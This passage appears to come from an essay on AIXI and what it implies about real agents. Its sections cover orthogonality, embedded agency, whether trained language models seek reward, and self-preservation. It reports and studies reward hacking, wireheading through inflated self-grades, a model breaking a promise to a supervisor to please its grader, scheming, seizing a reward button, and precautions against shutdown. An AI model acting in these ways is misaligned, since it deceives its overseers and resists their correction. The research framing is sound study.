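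This is probably the most promising treatment of damage among these agents, but the robot has to survive some milder injuries first and generalise from them to fatal ones. The convergence theorem also assumes that Self-AIXI's own rule produces all its actions, which is not true if a magnet has disturbed the robot's circuits.

Upgrades are harder to represent because all the AIXI variants in the table calculate without limits. Reflective AIXI would not give up any reward for a faster processor, since it already has the exact answer to every calculation the processor could do. Wyeth and Hutter consider this its one serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself. Although no theorem covers this case, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI might notice that its actions had earned more reward after each past upgrade, predict that they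 would improve again after the next one, and so have a reason to seek it.

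## What can be inferred from AIXI about other agents

People use AIXI as an existence proof that a certain kind of agent is possible in principle, as the limit that agents approach as they improve, and as a forecast of how the systems people build will behave.

The existence proof requires only a well-defined agent with the property in question. Treating AIXI as a limit also requires that better agents come closer to AIXI with respect to that property. A forecast requires that real systems share the feature of AIXI that produces the behaviour, which is usually that it chooses its actions by adding up expected rewards.

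### Whether intelligence is compatible with any goal

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Some philosophers disagree because they think reason itself requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and uses AIXI as an example.

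Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent. Armstrong argues that, apart from such cases, highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist.

AIXI can be given a measurable goal through a signal that gives reward when the goal is met. It learns and plans the same way whatever the signal rewards. AIXI might predict every sentence of the best argument for behaving morally, but the argument would affect its actions only if it changed the reward AIXI expected.

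Armstrong answers the objection that AIXI cannot exist by pointing out that AIXItl is computable. Because AIXItl would still take absurdly long to run, he then imagines an AIXI-like super-agent whose task is to design a machine for our world that pursues the same goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that even this designer would fail for some goals.

This thought experiment proves less than it seems to, because the super-agent would find the best machine that physics allows, and that machine might be mediocre. Still, anyone who rejects the argument needs to explain why a brilliant machine would become impossible when only its goal changed. Armstrong likewise says that the case for agents we could build is not a proof.

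The objection about computability is easier to answer. Leike and Hutter showed that an ordinary program can find nearly optimal actions in a known computable environment, and this works for any computable reward. Such a program might be too slow to use, but it is enough for an existence proof.

A more serious problem is that AIXI's final goal is always reward, whatever behavior its signal rewards. It would seize control of the signal if that brought more reward than doing the task, which is the concern that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne raised. Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal, but they matter here. Replacing the reward with a utility function, as Hibbard and later Wyeth and Hutter did, fixes the example, because the agent then has a different final goal for each function but still learns and plans in the same way.

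With that repair, the argument shows that skill at prediction and planning does not force an agent to have any particular goal, though it does not show which goals are likely. Armstrong considers the thesis mainly a warning to designers that they cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

### AIXI as the limit of machine intelligence

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence, because extrapolating from current systems could miss what is new about superintelligence. They see a possible route from current methods towards AIXI. Training a huge network to predict text can be seen as a bounded approximation of universal prediction, and Self-AIXI and AIQI show that prediction can do most of what AIXI does. Genewein and colleagues say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They also compare the theory to thermodynamics, from which people cannot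 immediately work out how to build a modern engine.

AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is a network design together with its training method. Comparing AIXI with a trained language model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. A specialised system could still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

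A high score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure says little about behaviour in any one world. Let $D$ be the set of environments in which a policy $\pi$ gets less reward than AIXI. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the gap between their scores satisfies

$$\Upsilon(\text{AIXI})-\Upsilon(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\in D}w_\nu$$

If the shortest description of our world takes 300 bits, its prior weight is $2^{-300}$. An agent could then fail completely in our world and lose less than $10^{-90}$ of its score.

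Giving both agents plenty of data about our world largely removes this problem, because most of the weight then goes to worlds like ours. But an agent can earn nearly as much reward as AIXI while behaving very differently. If honest work brings a reward of 0.99 per step and seizing the reward button brings 1, an agent that works and never touches the button comes within 0.01 per step of an AIXI that seizes it.

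*Embedded Agency* objects that AIXI's idealisation removes the hardest questions. Its example is Emmy, a robot that is part of the world it acts on and is too small to store an exact model of that world. Emmy may build a successor more intelligent than itself and have to trust the successor with its goals. Emmy's parts may also work against each other. AIXI has none of these problems because it has unlimited computing power and is not part of its environment.

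The *five-and-ten problem* shows how self-knowledge can make choosing harder. An agent can take either a \$5 note or a \$10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds none, it takes the \$10 by default. One sentence it could try to prove is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

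1. If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the \$5.
2. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false.
3. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anything that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself.

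Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5 instead of the \$10 it would have taken with less time. AIXI avoids this problem because its environment programs take its action as an input, so they specify what would happen if it took the \$10, even if it doesn't. An agent that doesn't separate its action from its environment in this way does not necessarily get closer to AIXI's choice by thinking longer.

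Wyeth thinks many criticisms of AIXI are roughly right but too informal to show exactly where AIXI fails and why. Complexity theorists routinely formalize obstacles as theorems, and Wyeth wants researchers to do the same for AIXI. For example, the work on joint AIXI identified a specific failure and a partial fix, which is more informative than the general complaint that AIXI cannot model itself.

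Wyeth also points out that the standard training of language models does not address embeddedness either, though many people expect these models to become generally intelligent. This is a good argument for studying AIXI, but not for treating it as a guide to self-improvement, which Wyeth agrees the original model does not cover. As a limit, AIXI is most informative about learning from data, where Solomonoff's bounds apply.

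### Whether trained systems seek reward

AIXI uses expected reward to choose each action. In many reinforcement learning methods, reward arrives after the action and determines how training changes the network. REINFORCE, a simple method of this kind, uses the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ after history $h$, $R$ is the reward, $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A reward above the average makes the action more likely in future, and one below it makes the action less likely. The network doesn't need to receive $R$ as an input or predict it.

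Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its own network. But if it cares about putting rubbish away by then, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because that would train it to press buttons instead.

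One reply is that training selects for systems that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many genes as possible.

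Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as Turner knows, AIXI is not the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. In the essay, Turner did not analyse language models already trained on text. These models have learned about reward from that text before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning about reward that they already produce. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely.

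*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why training might favour reward-seeking. A motivation gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. If some of the tests that grade a program are wrong, a system that only wants to write correct code will lose reward on those tests, while a reward-seeker will pass them too. A reward-seeker can also work out what an unfamiliar task rewards, whereas a habit learned on old tasks may not help.

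However, two other kinds of system could do equally well in training. One wants something in the distant future and earns reward so that it will still have influence later, which Mallen and Shlegeris call scheming. The other has a mix of narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris treat reward-seeking as only one possible outcome of training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

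*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when a model controls its own reward. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did three kinds of task under three conditions. In the first, the models graded their own answers, and the grade was the reward. In the second, they still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure. In the third, the control, they received the outside reward and gave no grades.

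The effect was largest in summarising news articles. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and letting the grades set the reward added about 0.37.

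AIXI would also give itself the highest grade in this experiment, but the result does not show that the models had AIXI's aim. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, $R$ was high and the update made high grades more likely, which would happen even in a network with no concept of reward.

Larger models provide stronger evidence. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes how reward hacking has shifted from accidental to deliberate, with models now reasoning about how they are evaluated and knowingly misbehaving to get high reward. But a model's stated reasoning may not reveal why it acts, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed.

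Two copies of a model were trained on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so neither copy had an example of model behavior to imitate.

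Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They then applied it to a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, at four stages of its reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

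They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
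|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model usually left the task unfinished when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a habit of finishing tasks would not explain the late result. Models trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

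This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader can influence what a trained model does, even on matters as arbitrary as quotation marks. It comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The experiment also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake, as AIXI seeks reward, from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Nor does it show whether the model would pursue a particular reward number rather than the grader's approval, because none of the tests let it set its reward directly.

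How much a system gains from seizing power also depends on the period over which it counts reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as one that wants reward in the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Like BoMAI, such a system has little to gain from seizing power if its episodes are short, but much more if it treats its entire deployment as one episode. AIXI's reasons to fortify a reward button may therefore not apply to a system with short episodes.

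Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a test in which developers credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode would accept, even if it knew that developers would retrain it afterwards. A schemer would refuse, to protect its later influence. AIXI with a long horizon might also refuse. If it could get either 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing, or 0.6 per step for 1,000 steps, it would choose the second option, because that adds up to 600 rather than 10. AIXI can therefore be a poor model even of a system that seeks reward.

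### Whether other agents would protect themselves

The case for a general drive to self-preservation does not depend on AIXI. Armstrong notes the common argument that agents with almost any final goal would benefit from gaining power and becoming more intelligent. Staying in operation is useful for similar reasons. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of shutdown by $p$ and costs $c$. Let $V_{\text{on}}$ be how well the agent expects its goal to go if it keeps running, and $V_{\text{off}}$ how well if it doesn't. The precaution is worthwhile when

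$$p\,(V_{\text{on}}-V_{\text{off}})>c$$

This assumes that the agent cares about what happens later, can foresee the shutdown, and compares the outcomes of its actions. It must also expect its goal to be better met if it keeps running, and have a way to prevent the shutdown without losing more than it gains. The inequality requires neither a reward signal nor a universal prior.

Suppose a robot values a finished wall at 10 and has a 90 per cent chance of finishing it if it isn't shut down. It can take a precaution that lowers its chance of shutdown by 50 percentage points but loses 1 unit of value. If nobody else would build the wall, the expected benefit of the precaution is $0.5\times 9=4.5$, so the robot takes it. If a replacement would have an 85 per cent chance of finishing, the benefit is only $0.5\times(9-8.5)=0.25$, so the robot doesn't take it. An AIXI-like agent that gets a reward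 of 10 for the wall would still take the precaution if shutdown ended its percepts, because it would receive no reward for the replacement's work.

Some of AIXI's behaviour follows from details of its definition that other agents may not share. AIXI values its future after death at 0, so lowering every reward by the same amount can make it prefer to die. For an agent that values walls, $V_{\text{off}}$ instead depends on what happens to the wall. AIXI also assumes that it will always choose well, so it can overlook damage to its computer that an agent able to predict its own mistakes would try to prevent. Self-preservation can therefore be stronger in AIXI than in some agents and weaker than in others.

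For trained systems, the least certain assumption is that they choose by comparing outcomes. Drawing on the paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner described an agent that surveys everything it could bring about and picks the best, and told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising over outcomes in this way seemed an unnatural way to get the alignment properties we want. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek power because power helps with almost any long-term goal, but they think some patchworks of narrower motivations would not be particularly goal-directed. Højmark and colleagues measured coding style and honesty rather than resistance to shutdown, so their results don't settle which description fits o3.
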